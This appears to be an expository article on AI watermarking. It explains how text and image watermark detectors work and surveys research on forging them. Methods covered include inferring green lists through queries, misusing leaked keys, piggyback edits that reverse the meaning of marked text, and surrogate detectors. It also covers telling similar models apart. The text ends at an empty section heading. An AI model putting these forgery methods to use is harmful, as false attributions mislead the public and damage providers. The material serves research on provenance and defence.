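# Forging AI watermarks and telling similar models apart

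## How a watermark detector works and what counts as a forgery

An AI watermark is a statistical pattern in text, images, audio or video produced by a generative model. People don't notice it. The company that runs the model (the provider) adds the pattern using a secret number, the key. The provider also has a program, the detector, that scores content for that key's pattern and reports a watermark when the score passes a threshold. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had watermarked over ten billion images and video frames by 2025. Google also watermarks text from its Gemini chatbot, and Anthropic announced a text watermark for its model Claude in August 2026.

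Providers built watermarks mainly to stop machine output from passing as human work, so early research focused mainly on removal, the attack that makes marked content pass as unmarked. The opposite attack, called forgery or spoofing, makes content that the provider did not generate pass the provider's detector. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023), described the danger to his guest Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had designed a text watermark at OpenAI. A rival company could build a chatbot that says horrible things and watermark its output "to prove that OpenAI said it".

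If outsiders can forge a watermark, detecting it is weak evidence of who made the content. Detection is also weak evidence if two models carry the same watermark. Both problems come from how the watermark gets into the content.

### How a key steers the choice of words

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, and the software running the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities.

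That draw matters much more in some places than in others. After "The ball rolls down the", a model may give "hill" more than 99% of the probability. Elsewhere, a dozen continuations may be about equally good. Entropy measures how spread out the probability is, and almost all of a text watermark's signal comes from high-entropy draws, where a different choice would have been just as good.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, gave the scheme that most later work starts from. It adds these steps to the writing of each token:

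1. The model computes its logits as usual.
2. The software feeds the previous token into a hash function, which turns it into a fixed but random-looking number, and uses that number to seed a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, holding a share γ of all tokens, and a red list holding the rest.
4. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
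5. The softmax and the random draw proceed as before.

With δ = 2, every green token's weight grows about 7.4-fold relative to the red ones. Between two equally likely words, one green and one red, the model picks the green one about 88% of the time. A red word that starts out with 99% of the probability is still picked at least 90% of the time, so the text stays sensible. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a hard version that bans red tokens outright. It works badly when one word is nearly certain, because that word might be red. For example, "Obama" might be on the red list after "Barack", and the model then couldn't write it.

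The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. It goes through the finished text, rebuilds the green list at each position from the token before, and counts how many tokens are green. Text whose author had no access to the lists should land on green with a share of about γ. The detector expresses the surplus as a z-score, the distance from that expectation in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

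Here G is the number of green tokens and T is the length of the text in tokens. With γ = 0.5, the expected number of green tokens in a 200-token text is 100, and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1. If the text has 130 green tokens, z is about 4.2. A score that high would occur by chance in roughly 1 text in 100,000.

Real marked text usually scores much higher. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues had the small open model OPT-1.3B continue news articles for 200 tokens, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the average count was 159.5 green tokens, a z of about 8.4. At a threshold of z = 4, the detector caught 98.4% of the marked texts. The misses were mostly low-entropy passages, often ones the model had memorised. In theory, that threshold gives a false positive rate (the share of unmarked, unforged texts that the detector wrongly flags) of 3 in 100,000. Their experiments used about 500 texts per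 setting, far too few to check a rate that low.

The first version of the scheme is public, so anyone who has the hash function and the generator can run the detector or compose text out of green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore add a private mode, in which the lists also depend on a secret key and on several preceding tokens instead of one. But the attacks they list assume an adversary who wants text without the watermark.

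### Changing only the source of the randomness

Unlike the green-list scheme, which shifts the model's probabilities, another family of schemes replaces only the source of randomness used to draw tokens. Aaronson presented the idea in November 2022, while on leave at OpenAI, in a talk published as *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He reasoned that language models already draw their tokens at random, so the provider can draw them with a pseudorandom function instead. The results look random to anyone who doesn't have the function's key.

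He gave the exact rule on AXRP. For each candidate token, the key and the few tokens before it determine a number r between 0 and 1. The software computes r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives that candidate, and picks the candidate with the largest result. If the candidates are equally likely, it picks the one with the largest r. An unlikely token has a large exponent, which pushes its result towards zero, so it is picked only if its r is very close to 1.

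The exponent makes each candidate win exactly as often as it would in an ordinary draw. If r is uniformly random, the chance that a candidate's result falls below x is x^p, so its density at x is p·x^(p−1). A candidate with result x wins if all its rivals fall below x, which happens with chance x^(1−p) because their probabilities add up to 1 − p. The product of this chance and the density is p, because the powers of x cancel. Integrating over x from 0 to 1 gives a total chance of winning of p.

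The detector can recompute r for every token in the text, although it cannot recover the probabilities without the prompt. It adds up log(1/(1 − r)) over all the tokens. In unmarked text, each token contributes 1 on average. If the model had four equally likely options, a marked token contributes about 2.1 on average, because the chosen token had the highest of four random numbers. If the model had only one option, the watermark adds nothing to the average. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed for detection grows with the inverse square of the average entropy per token, and only logarithmically with the desired confidence. In the OpenAI prototype, a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough.

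OpenAI did not deploy the prototype, but Google deployed a related scheme, SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. Its central step is a knockout tournament between candidate tokens. The software hashes the last four tokens together with the key to get a seed, then uses the seed to generate several scoring functions. Each function gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. With three functions, the software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, repeats allowed, and pairs them off. In each pair, the token with the higher score under the first function advances, and ties are broken at random. The four winners compete under the second function, and the remaining two under the third. The winner becomes the next token.

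Most of the paper's experiments used 30 rounds. That would require drawing about a billion candidates per token, so practical versions adjust the probabilities directly instead.

To detect the mark, the software recomputes the 0s and 1s for the tokens in the text and averages them. Unmarked text averages about one half, and marked text averages higher. In the first round, a match between two different candidates gives a winner with the value 1 three times out of four, because only a pair of zeros fails to produce one. A match between two copies of the same token gives no advantage, so this mark, like the others, is weaker when entropy is low. With two competitors per match, each token keeps its original probability, averaged over all seeds. Matches with more competitors give a stronger mark but lower the text's quality somewhat. Google tested the quality-preserving version on about 20 million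 live Gemini responses, and the share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% between marked and unmarked responses.

Claude's text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, as Aaronson notes in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026). Good text quality does not make a watermark secure against forgery. Dathathri and colleagues, who developed SynthID-Text, list "stealing, spoofing and scrubbing attacks" among the known weaknesses of watermarks like theirs.

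### Marks in images

Google's image watermark is post-hoc, meaning that the provider adds it to the pixels of a finished image. Gowal and colleagues trained two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image and returns a nearly identical one that contains the mark, and the decoder takes any image and returns a score for the mark's presence. They trained the networks to keep the mark invisible but still detectable after cropping, compression, filters and other common changes. The encoder can also embed a payload, a string of bits that may identify a model or a customer. The version that Google offers to partners holds 136 bits in an image of 512 by 512 pixels. Because the encoder works on pixels alone, Google can use the same mark for all its present and future image generators, but anyone who can run the encoder can also add the mark to a photograph.

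A latent-noise watermark is added at the start of image generation. Diffusion models make an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. The provider uses the key to choose or shape that starting noise, for instance by working a ring-shaped pattern into it. The noise still looks ordinary to anyone without the key. To detect the watermark, software runs the diffusion process backwards from the image, estimates the starting noise and compares the estimate with the key's pattern. Some of these schemes don't reduce image quality, since no one alters the finished image, but they are tied to a particular kind of generator, and running the process backwards takes a lot of computation. Sources can disagree about which method a product uses. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists SynthID among the watermarks added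 during generation, whereas the Google engineers who built it call it post-hoc.

### What the detector tests

All these detectors test whether content fits one key's pattern better than would be expected by chance. *Watermarking GenAI (Part 2)*, a set of lecture slides (Wang, 2025), defines the text detector as a function that takes a key and a sequence of tokens and outputs 0 or 1. Neither input identifies the model, the account or the user. Attributing the content to the provider's model is a further inference, which holds only as long as nobody else can produce the pattern.

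Even when a watermark identifies the company, it may not identify the model. According to Google's *SynthID* documentation for developers, models with the same tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) can share one watermark and one detector, provided that the detector's training examples cover all of them. A positive result then points only to the group. A payload can identify a model or a customer, but it is also part of the watermark pattern, and Gowal and colleagues count manipulating it among the attacks they have to plan for.

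According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the company's own key is similarly limited and can only be used to estimate how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text. It can't be used to confirm that a human wrote the text or to detect another company's AI, which would use a different key. The watermark contains no information about the user.

### Four events that end in a wrong attribution

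If a detector reports a watermark and somebody wrongly concludes that the provider's model wrote the text, the mistake may have any of four different causes.

Detectors sometimes flag unmarked text by chance. At 3 false positives in 100,000, a platform that checks a million human texts should expect about 30 wrong reports. The true rate can be higher than the formula gives, because the formula treats each token as an independent coin flip. If a text repeats "Barack Obama" forty times and "Obama" is green after "Barack", the detector counts the same chance result forty times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each such pair only once. For images, Gowal and colleagues instead compare each score with the scores of a held-out set of unmarked images. This is sounder, but it cannot be used to estimate a false positive probability smaller than about one divided by the size of the set.

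A detection can also mean that someone without the key forged the mark by learning enough of the pattern to imitate it. The false positive rate offers no protection against this. In the wording of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the z-test rejects the hypothesis that the text arose "with no knowledge of the red list rule". A forger who has worked out part of the rule makes that hypothesis false, so the detector is right to reject it. Even a p-value of one in a billion doesn't show whether the provider or a forger had that knowledge.

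A forger who has a leaked key doesn't need to learn the watermark. In the text schemes above, the same key places and detects the mark, so anyone who has it can apply the provider's sampling procedure to their own model and produce unlimited marked text. Google's documentation warns developers to keep each watermark configuration private because it could otherwise be "trivially replicable" by others. Publishing the key so that the public can check text themselves would also allow anyone to forge the mark. Aaronson considered publishing it and concluded that the key must stay secret if the mark is to help against false attributions to the provider.

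The remaining case involves no attacker. The mark is genuine and the provider's model chose some of the words, but most of the content is a person's. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that a text may trigger the detector even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it. Two days later, Anthropic explained that light proofreading usually leaves too little of the mark to detect because Claude mostly copies the person's words, while a translation carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word.

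The green-list formula shows why the two statements are consistent. Suppose a document has 1,000 tokens, γ = 0.5, and 80% of the tokens the model chose are green, as in the OPT experiment. If the model chose 20 of the tokens, the expected z is about 0.4, too low to detect the watermark. If it chose 300, the expected z is about 5.7, which is above the threshold even though the document is 70% human. A detector that reports only one score for the whole document cannot distinguish this case from a shorter text that the model wrote alone. Anthropic concedes that the mark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this".

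Of these four, only the imitated pattern and the abused key are forgeries, since in both a person gets the detector to accept content that the provider did not generate. An edited copy of a genuine marked answer is a borderline case. Aaronson's score is a sum over short runs of tokens, so it survives the insertion or deletion of a few words. Designers want this property, which is called robustness. But inserting a "not" into a genuine marked answer also leaves nearly every run intact. The detector still reports the mark, and the provider seems to have said the opposite of what its model wrote. By the definition used here, that is also a forgery, and it requires no knowledge of the pattern.

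### What an attacker may have to work with

Whether forging a watermark without the key is feasible depends on what the forger can obtain, so any result about forgery needs a list of the resources the forger is assumed to have.

A forger's most basic resource is a collection of marked samples. Anyone with an account can collect a chatbot's answers and find many more on the web. For images, it is more useful to have the same picture with and without its mark, because subtracting one from the other shows what the encoder added. Gowal and colleagues identify such pairs as a particular danger for post-hoc systems. The pairs stay internal in Google's own products, but a business customer who buys marking as a service has both versions of every image.

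An attacker who can query the marked model can choose prompts that repeatedly produce the same few contexts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues pointed out in their original paper that the attacker can then tabulate which tokens follow a given context unusually often and begin to infer the green list without the key. They estimated that mapping *every* list takes a number of tokens equal to the vocabulary size raised to the power 1 + h, where h is the number of preceding tokens that determine the list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is a conceivable 2.5 billion tokens for h = 1, but an impractical 3 × 10²³ or so for h = 4. These figures overstate the difficulty of forgery, because a text needs only a modest surplus of green tokens to pass and the forger therefore doesn't need every list.

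An attacker with access to the detector can work by trial and error, changing a word or a few pixels, checking the result and keeping the changes that help. Google's documentation offers developers three options: a detector that nobody outside can use, one that outsiders can query over the internet but not download, and one released to everyone. The difficulty of an attack also depends heavily on details such as whether the service returns a graded score or only a yes or no, and how many queries it permits.

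Finally, a forger of text needs another model to write it, and it helps if that model resembles the target. If the two share a tokenizer, patterns learned from one apply directly to the other. Kirchenbauer and colleagues assumed in 2023 that public models would be much weaker than the marked one. That made sense for removal, since a person with an equally good unmarked model has no reason to take text from a marked one and remove the mark. The argument doesn't apply to forgery, because a forger wants text from elsewhere to be attributed to the provider. For images, the attacker trains a copy of the detector, called a surrogate, and searches for small pixel changes that make the copy report a mark. The attacker then tries those changes on the original detector, because changes that fool one neural network often fool another.

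## Mathematical results on whether a watermark can be unforgeable

Cryptographers turn a claim such as "nobody can forge this" into a game whose rules specify what the attacker is given and what counts as a win. A scheme is secure if every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has only a negligible chance of winning. "Negligible" means that the chance shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the key's length, so a somewhat longer key makes the attack impractical.

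### The forgery game for signatures and for watermarks

Watermark researchers borrowed their game from digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update comes from them. A signer holds a secret signing key and publishes a matching key for checking signatures. In the game, the attacker gets the public key and can request signatures on as many messages as they like. They win if they then produce a valid signature on any other message. Changing one character makes a new message, so an attacker who could move a comma in a signed contract and produce a valid signature for the altered version would win.

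*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, by Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, adapts this game to text. The attacker gets the detection key and collects marked answers to prompts of their choice, then has to produce a new text that the detector accepts. The definition of "new" has to change, because a useful detector should still report the mark when somebody pastes a marked paragraph into a longer document. If any change made a text new, such copying would win the game. The paper counts a text as a forgery only if it shares no run of consecutive tokens, of some fixed length, with any genuine answer. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) uses a version for providers who keep the detection key to themselves, in which the attacker can submit texts to the detector but never sees the key.

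Most watermarking papers prove soundness, a weaker property than unforgeability, which means that the detector will almost never flag text written independently of the key. Like a low false positive rate, soundness does not protect against a forger, because the forger has seen marked text, which depends on the key. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, call soundness too narrow even for honest writers, since hardly anyone can now avoid all contact with language model output.

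### Why a hidden mark is still open to forgery

A watermark is undetectable if nobody without the key can tell the marked model from the unmarked one. This is also defined as a game, in which the attacker sends prompts to one of the two models without knowing which, and has to guess. An undetectable watermark is hard to forge by learning its pattern, because the forger can't see the pattern. But a forger can also take one marked sample and reuse whatever is in it.

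Images show this most clearly. Some latent-noise watermarks give every image its own fresh starting noise, which provably looks ordinary to anyone without the key. But running a diffusion model backwards requires no secret, as Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reject and Report*, point out. A forger can take a single marked image, estimate its starting noise with a public model, and generate a quite different picture from that noise. The detector recovers roughly the same noise from the new picture and reports the mark, although the forger never found out which feature of the noise it checks. (Wang and colleagues propose a design that flags such fakes.)

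An unforgeable mark doesn't have to be hidden. For example, a provider can print a digital signature under every answer that everyone can see but nobody can forge. *PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026), whose image scheme attaches a cryptographic proof to the exact pixels, also treats being unforgeable and being hidden as separate properties that can in principle be combined.

### Hiding a signature in the next stretch of text

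A visible signature is easy to delete, so Fairoze and colleagues hide it in the wording. Their scheme works as follows:

1. The model writes a stretch of ℓ tokens in the ordinary way. This stretch is the message.
2. The software hashes the message and signs the hash with the provider's secret key.
3. An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to the signature, so that a few wrong bits do no harm. The software then scrambles the result with a second hash of the message, which makes the bits look random.
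4. The model writes another block of ℓ tokens, and the software hashes that block down to a single bit. If the bit equals the next bit of the scrambled signature, the block stays. If not, the software throws it away and the model writes a different one. Each attempt succeeds about half the time.
5. Step 4 repeats until the text contains the whole signature. Then a new message can begin.

Step 4 is called rejection sampling. The detector tries every position in a text as the possible start of a message. At each position, it hashes the blocks that follow to recover the bits, unscrambles them, corrects errors, and checks the signature with the public key. Anyone can run the detector because it needs no secret.

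Forging this mark is at least as hard as forging a signature, provided that the hash functions behave like truly random functions, a common idealisation in cryptography. To prove this, suppose that an attacker could produce an accepted text that shares no run of ℓ tokens with any genuine answer. The detector must have found a valid signature in that text, on a message that the provider never signed. The attacker could extract that message and signature, which would count as a forgery under the standard definition of signature security.

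The proofs about text quality and reliable detection also assume that every run of ℓ tokens contains enough entropy. Real text sometimes violates this assumption. When the next words are almost certain and hash to the wrong bit, resampling does not help, so the software stops trying and embeds the wrong bit, which the error correction later repairs.

Edits break the mark easily. Changing one character of the message means its hash no longer matches the signature. Changing one in an early signature block makes about half of the later bits wrong, because each hash also covers all earlier blocks. The prototype could correct two wrong bits. Its ℓ was 16 or 32 characters, and it needed about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens to hold one message and its signature of 328 bits (360 with error correction). A long text can hold several such pairs, and one intact pair is enough for detection. But the theorem guarantees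 detection only if a run of text twice as long as a pair survives unedited, and one well-placed edit per pair removes the mark completely.

The guarantee against forgery also has a gap. The signature covers only the message, and the theorem shows only that an accepted text shares one run of ℓ tokens with a genuine answer. With the prototype's settings, that run could be 16 characters, or about three words. Because the hash functions are public, somebody could in principle keep those words and add different text that hashes to the same signature bits. The detector would accept the result, but the definition would not count it as a forgery. Fairoze and colleagues note that designers can choose a longer message, which narrows the gap but requires more text.

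### Pseudorandom codes

Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, wanted a watermark that is undetectable and survives heavy editing. An ordinary error-correcting code turns a message into a longer string, called a codeword, with enough redundancy that a decoder can recover the message even if the codeword is damaged. That redundancy usually leaves a visible pattern. In a pseudorandom code, the codewords look random to anyone without the key, however many they see.

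To mark a text, the software treats it as a string of bits and lets a codeword influence the choice of each bit. Suppose the model gives the next bit a 30% chance of being 1. If the codeword has a 1 at that position, the software raises the chance to 60%, and if it has a 0, it lowers the chance to zero. Codeword bits look like fair coin flips, so the average remains 30%. The text bit always matches the codeword bit when the model gives 0 and 1 equal chances, but the codeword has almost no influence when one value is nearly certain. The finished text is a noisy copy of the codeword, so the detector runs the decoder on it.

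The decoder's key is a long list of parity checks. Each check covers a few positions whose bits should add up to an even number. An unrelated string passes about half of the checks by chance, and a damaged codeword passes noticeably more. With 10,000 checks, an unrelated string fails 5,000, give or take 50, and Christ and Gunn's detector reports a watermark if fewer than 4,000 fail.

The mark survives random changes to any fixed fraction of the bits, as long as that fraction is below one half and the text has enough entropy. The claim that the codewords look random rests on assumptions that known problems are hard, chiefly learning parity with noise. A reviewer pointed out that one of these assumptions was false for the parameters Christ and Gunn first chose, so they changed the parameters and kept all their results. The original robustness proof also assumed that an attacker who damages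 a codeword has not seen any others. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) drops that assumption and covers attackers who collect many marked texts and query the detector. Christ, Golowich and colleagues write in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) that pseudorandom codes are equivalent to watermarks with strong robustness and quality guarantees.

None of these guarantees is about forgery. The code's soundness condition covers only strings fixed before the provider drew the key. An ideal pseudorandom code comes closer, because its decoder rejects any string that is far from every codeword, even one chosen by an attacker. That would be enough for a model whose every output bit is a fair coin flip, since its answers are codewords. Lin and colleagues explain why it fails for real language, where an answer only resembles its codeword. Suppose a genuine answer agrees with its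 codeword in 70% of the bits and the detector accepts this much agreement. A second text could agree with the codeword equally well, but with its mismatches in unrelated places. The two texts would then agree with each other in only about 58% of the bits, where unrelated texts agree in 50%. The detector would therefore accept a text that looks unlike anything the model wrote. This doesn't show that a forger could find such a text without the key, but the code's guarantees don't rule it out.

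Christ and Gunn therefore offer two detectors for the same watermark. They sign the text the model has written so far and hide the signature in the codewords that shape the rest of the answer. The first detector, Detect, looks only for codewords and tolerates heavy editing. The second, AttrText, reads the signature and returns the part of the text that it covers, word for word. They prove that no efficient attacker can make AttrText return a passage that the model didn't write, as long as the signature scheme is secure. Each signature covers everything the model has written so far, whereas those in the prototype of Fairoze and colleagues cover only a short stretch.

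If a provider publishes the key for AttrText, anyone who has it can write text that passes Detect, because that key includes the code's own key. From then on, only AttrText is evidence of origin, and changing a single word in the signed part defeats it.

### Small edits that reverse the meaning

Christ and Gunn deliberately made AttrText fragile, because a mark that survives small edits lets a forger change "is safe" to "is not safe" in genuine text and keep the mark.

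*No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls this piggyback spoofing. It defines a watermark as robust if, for every text within a certain number of edits of a marked text, the detector still reports the mark with high probability. The reversed sentence is one of those texts, so a detector that rejected it would not meet the definition. No scheme can therefore be robust in this sense and also prevent the attack.

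The researchers tested three text watermarks, including the green-list scheme, on answers that the open models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B wrote to 500 prompts. In one experiment, they had GPT-4 change fewer than three words of each marked answer to make it inaccurate or reverse its meaning. For the green-list mark on Llama, 94.17% of the edited texts still scored above the usual threshold of z = 4. The researchers read a random 100 of them and judged 92 to be fluent and either inaccurate or opposite in meaning. One edited text describes Alan Turing as an American born in 1950 who contributed to musicology. Its z-score is 5.98, the same as before the edits.

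In the other experiment, they inserted toxic words at random positions until the detector stopped reporting the watermark. In the median answer, the watermark was still detectable after insertions equal to more than 20% of the answer's length, or about 40 insertions in a text of 200 tokens. OpenAI's moderation model rated the altered texts as violating its rules with a median confidence above 0.8, compared with about 0.01 for the originals.

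These numbers are unsurprising given the green-list formula. A marked text of 200 tokens, 160 of them green, has a z of about 8.5. If each word is one token, replacing two words can turn at most four tokens red, because the green lists for the two tokens after the replacements also change. Even then, z is still about 7.9. Forty scattered insertions lower z more, since they add 40 unmarked tokens and change the green lists for 40 others, but z should still be around 6.

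The attack needs only one query to the marked model, and it can change more than a word or two. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives an example in which a marked passage of praise becomes a harsh critique and still gets a detection score of 0.85.

*Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) raises two doubts about whether an edited answer counts as a forgery. It is unclear where edited model text ends and forged text begins, and the forger depends on the model to write most of the words, which limits what they can produce. This limit matters for a forger who wants a long manifesto that the model would refuse to write, but much less for one who wants to embarrass a provider with a single false medical claim, because the model will write the true version and the forger can then edit it.

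Pang and colleagues conclude that a robust mark is not suitable as the only proof of authenticity. They suggest adding a fragile, signature-based mark, but note that a single edit invalidates it. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) takes this approach, arguing that any single mark faces the same conflict between robust attribution and resistance to forgery.

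### Defining forgery as distance from every genuine output

The conflict between robustness and unforgeability comes partly from how forgery is defined. In the signature game, any changed text counts as a new text, so a robust mark can't be unforgeable in that sense. Song and Shahabi propose defining the right verdict by a complete log of the provider's prompts and answers. A text belongs to the provider if it is close enough to something in the log, by a rule that everybody can inspect. The watermark then substitutes for the log, and a detector is good if no efficient attacker can make its verdict differ from the one the log would give. In December 2025 they conjectured that a watermark could be both unforgeable in this sense and usefully robust, even against attackers who hold the detector's key.

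Two months later, Lin and colleagues gave a construction. Simplified, their definition is:

the detector accepts a text ⟺ the text is close to some answer that the attacker received from the model

Under this condition, every lightly edited answer must pass, which makes the watermark robust, and no other text may pass, which makes it unforgeable. The two requirements no longer conflict, because every text falls under exactly one of them.

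Lin and colleagues' scheme, like that of Fairoze and colleagues, hides a signature on each block of text in the next block. An ordinary signature would fail after a one-bit edit, so they instead sign a fingerprint of the block called a property-preserving hash. Anyone can compute from two blocks' fingerprints whether the blocks are close. The detector reads the fingerprint and its signature from one block, checks the signature, and then checks that the previous block is close to the one the provider fingerprinted. To pass off an unrelated text, a forger would have to either forge a signature on a new fingerprint or reuse an old fingerprint and make the comparison wrongly show the blocks as close. Lin and colleagues prove that both are infeasible under standard assumptions, and this part of the proof holds however little entropy the text has.

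The amount of editing the watermark can survive depends on who can run the detector. The scheme tolerates changes to a constant fraction of the bits if the provider keeps the detection key secret, but if the key is public, the fraction it tolerates shrinks towards zero as the blocks get longer.

Under this definition, the attack of Pang and colleagues is not forgery. Replacing the word "safe" with "deadly" in a long genuine answer changes only a few bits, so the detector accepts the edited answer, but the answer is too close to the original to count as forged. Closeness depends only on the number of differing bits at matching positions, not on meaning. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this is also a poor measure of editing, because inserting one word shifts everything after it, so a text that any reader would call nearly identical can count as far from the original.

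Because people copy parts of answers, the full definition also lets the detector accept a document if at least one sufficiently long passage is close to a genuine one, whatever the rest contains. Even within that passage, the proof doesn't cover the last block, which carries a signature but isn't itself signed.

Lin and colleagues respond to the first concession with a property they call recoverability. With the right kind of hash, the detector can identify which bits of a block somebody changed and so reconstruct what the model wrote. They prove that an attacker can't make the detector return a passage that the model never produced. A provider accused over the word "deadly" could then show that its model wrote "safe". Lin and colleagues leave whoever compares the two versions to judge whether an edited text should still count as the provider's, since they doubt that any single rule of closeness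 could settle every case.

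## How much text it takes to tell two similar models apart

A watermark may identify the provider but not which of its models wrote the text, even if nobody can forge it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models that carry the text watermark, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. A positive result is not enough to trace a harmful answer to one release, or to check whether a supplier used the expensive model it billed for. The amount of text needed to tell two models apart depends mostly on whether they share a key.

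### Models with different keys

If two models have different keys, it doesn't matter how similar they are. The second key makes its own random split of the vocabulary at every position, so a token that is green under the first key has only probability γ of being green under the second. The expected z under the wrong key is therefore 0. With γ = 0.5, a 200-token text with 160 green tokens under its own key has about 100 under the other. Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, confirmed for several text and image watermarks that a wrong key triggers the detector only at the false positive rate.

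With many keys, the false positives add up. If each of r independent tests has a false positive rate of α, the chance that at least one of them flags an unmarked text is

1 − (1 − α)^r

If a detector tests 20 keys at a false positive rate of 1% each, the chance that unmarked text matches at least one key is about 18%. Bringing that chance back down to 1% means lowering each key's rate to about 0.05%, which raises the threshold from z = 2.3 to z = 3.3. The higher threshold requires little extra text. A provider could even give each of a million users a separate key and keep the overall false positive rate at 1% with a threshold of about 5.6. If 80% of the marked tokens are green and γ = 0.5, the expected score reaches 5.6 after about 90 tokens, compared with 15 tokens to reach the threshold for a single key.

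It is much harder to tell which key produced each word. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks*, study documents that mix human passages with passages marked under several keys. The keys might belong to different users or products, or a provider might use one key when its model polishes a draft and another when it writes from scratch. They use Aaronson's scheme and test each token separately. At a 5% false positive rate per key, an unmarked token falsely matches at least one key 9.8% of the time with 2 keys and 80.6% of the time with 32.

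A single token carries little signal, and correcting for the number of keys tested leaves very little of it. For a model that always has four equally likely options, the paper calculates that a corrected test with 32 keys correctly labels only 3.4% as many tokens as a test that knows the right key in advance. The paper's detector recovers some of the loss by using neighbouring tokens, since adjacent words usually come from the same source.

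### Payloads that name a model or a user

As *HiMark* (2026) points out, a yes-or-no watermark can't carry a user's identity or a model's name, but a payload can. The simplest way to add one is to treat every possible message as a separate key and test them all. That works for a handful of models, but a 32-bit message has about 4.3 billion possible values.

*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) avoids this search. For every bit of the message, the key assigns each word in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. The software then favours words whose values match as many bits of the message as possible. To read the message, the decoder looks up the values of the words in the text and takes a majority vote for each bit.

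A majority vote always produces an answer, so a decoder that relies on one would find a user's name even in an essay written by a human. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore criticise most earlier work for measuring accuracy only on texts already known to contain a message. Their method tests each bit for statistical significance. Another remedy is to reserve some bits for checking. With k check bits, a random message passes about once in 2^k texts. If 16 of 32 bits were check bits, a false message would pass about once in 65,000 texts, and the remaining 16 bits could still distinguish 65,536 users.

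Editing the text makes a watermark's message harder to recover. Gloaguen and colleagues tested 32-bit messages in texts of 250 to 350 tokens, using watermarks weak enough to preserve the text's quality. After edits to 10% of the words, none of the tested schemes could recover a complete message. Their own scheme still got about 71% of the individual bits right, compared with 50% for guessing.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WeaveMark*, report much better results by adding error-correcting codes. They recovered 89.8% of 32-bit messages from unedited texts of 200 tokens, compared with 20.8% for BiMark, an earlier scheme. With 16-bit messages and 10% of the text replaced, they recovered 86.0%. The shorter message makes this test easier than that of Gloaguen and colleagues, so the two results don't directly conflict. Telling 19 models apart takes only 5 bits, so identifying a model should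 be much easier than identifying a user.

Using watermarks to identify users also creates a privacy problem. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) recommends anonymising or encrypting the embedded messages and advises against treating them as the only evidence in high-stakes cases. OpenAI, whose text watermark is called textGrain, says its watermarks contain no details about the user, organisation or prompt.

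Other designers are trying to make one detector cover more models. *ByteMark* (2026) proposes a watermark detectable from the published text alone, whichever tokenizer the model used. If several models used it with the same key and no payload, a positive result would leave even more models as possible sources.

### Two marks in one text

People often run one model's output through another, for instance to translate or paraphrase it. If both models add watermarks, the result may contain traces of both. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this watermark collision in *Lost in Overlap*. They had the open model LLaMA-2-13B write short texts with a green-list watermark (δ = 2), then paraphrase them with a different green-list key. They set both detectors to a 1% false positive rate.

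| Treatment of the marked text | First mark found | Second mark found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | – |
| Paraphrase without a mark | 71.7% | – |
| Paraphrase with a weak mark (δ = 2) | 52.8% | 19.8% |
| Paraphrase with a strong mark (δ = 5) | 4.1% | 97.4% |

The two watermarks interfere with each other because each new word can match both keys only by chance. When the second watermark is strong, the detectors attribute nearly every text to the model that paraphrased it and rarely to the model that supplied the content. When both watermarks are weak, many texts show neither clearly.

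In a few of Luo and colleagues' translation experiments, adding a second watermark made the first slightly easier to detect. Most of these increases were only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Luo and colleagues suggest that two keys with similar green lists could reinforce each other, so that nobody could tell which company's watermark was in the text. That would be a serious problem, but independently drawn keys should not produce similar lists.

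*Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, suggests putting different watermarks in different parts of a document, such as the title, abstract and main body. Providers would have to agree on who marks which part, and a model that rewrites the whole document would still overwrite all the watermarks.

### Models that share a key

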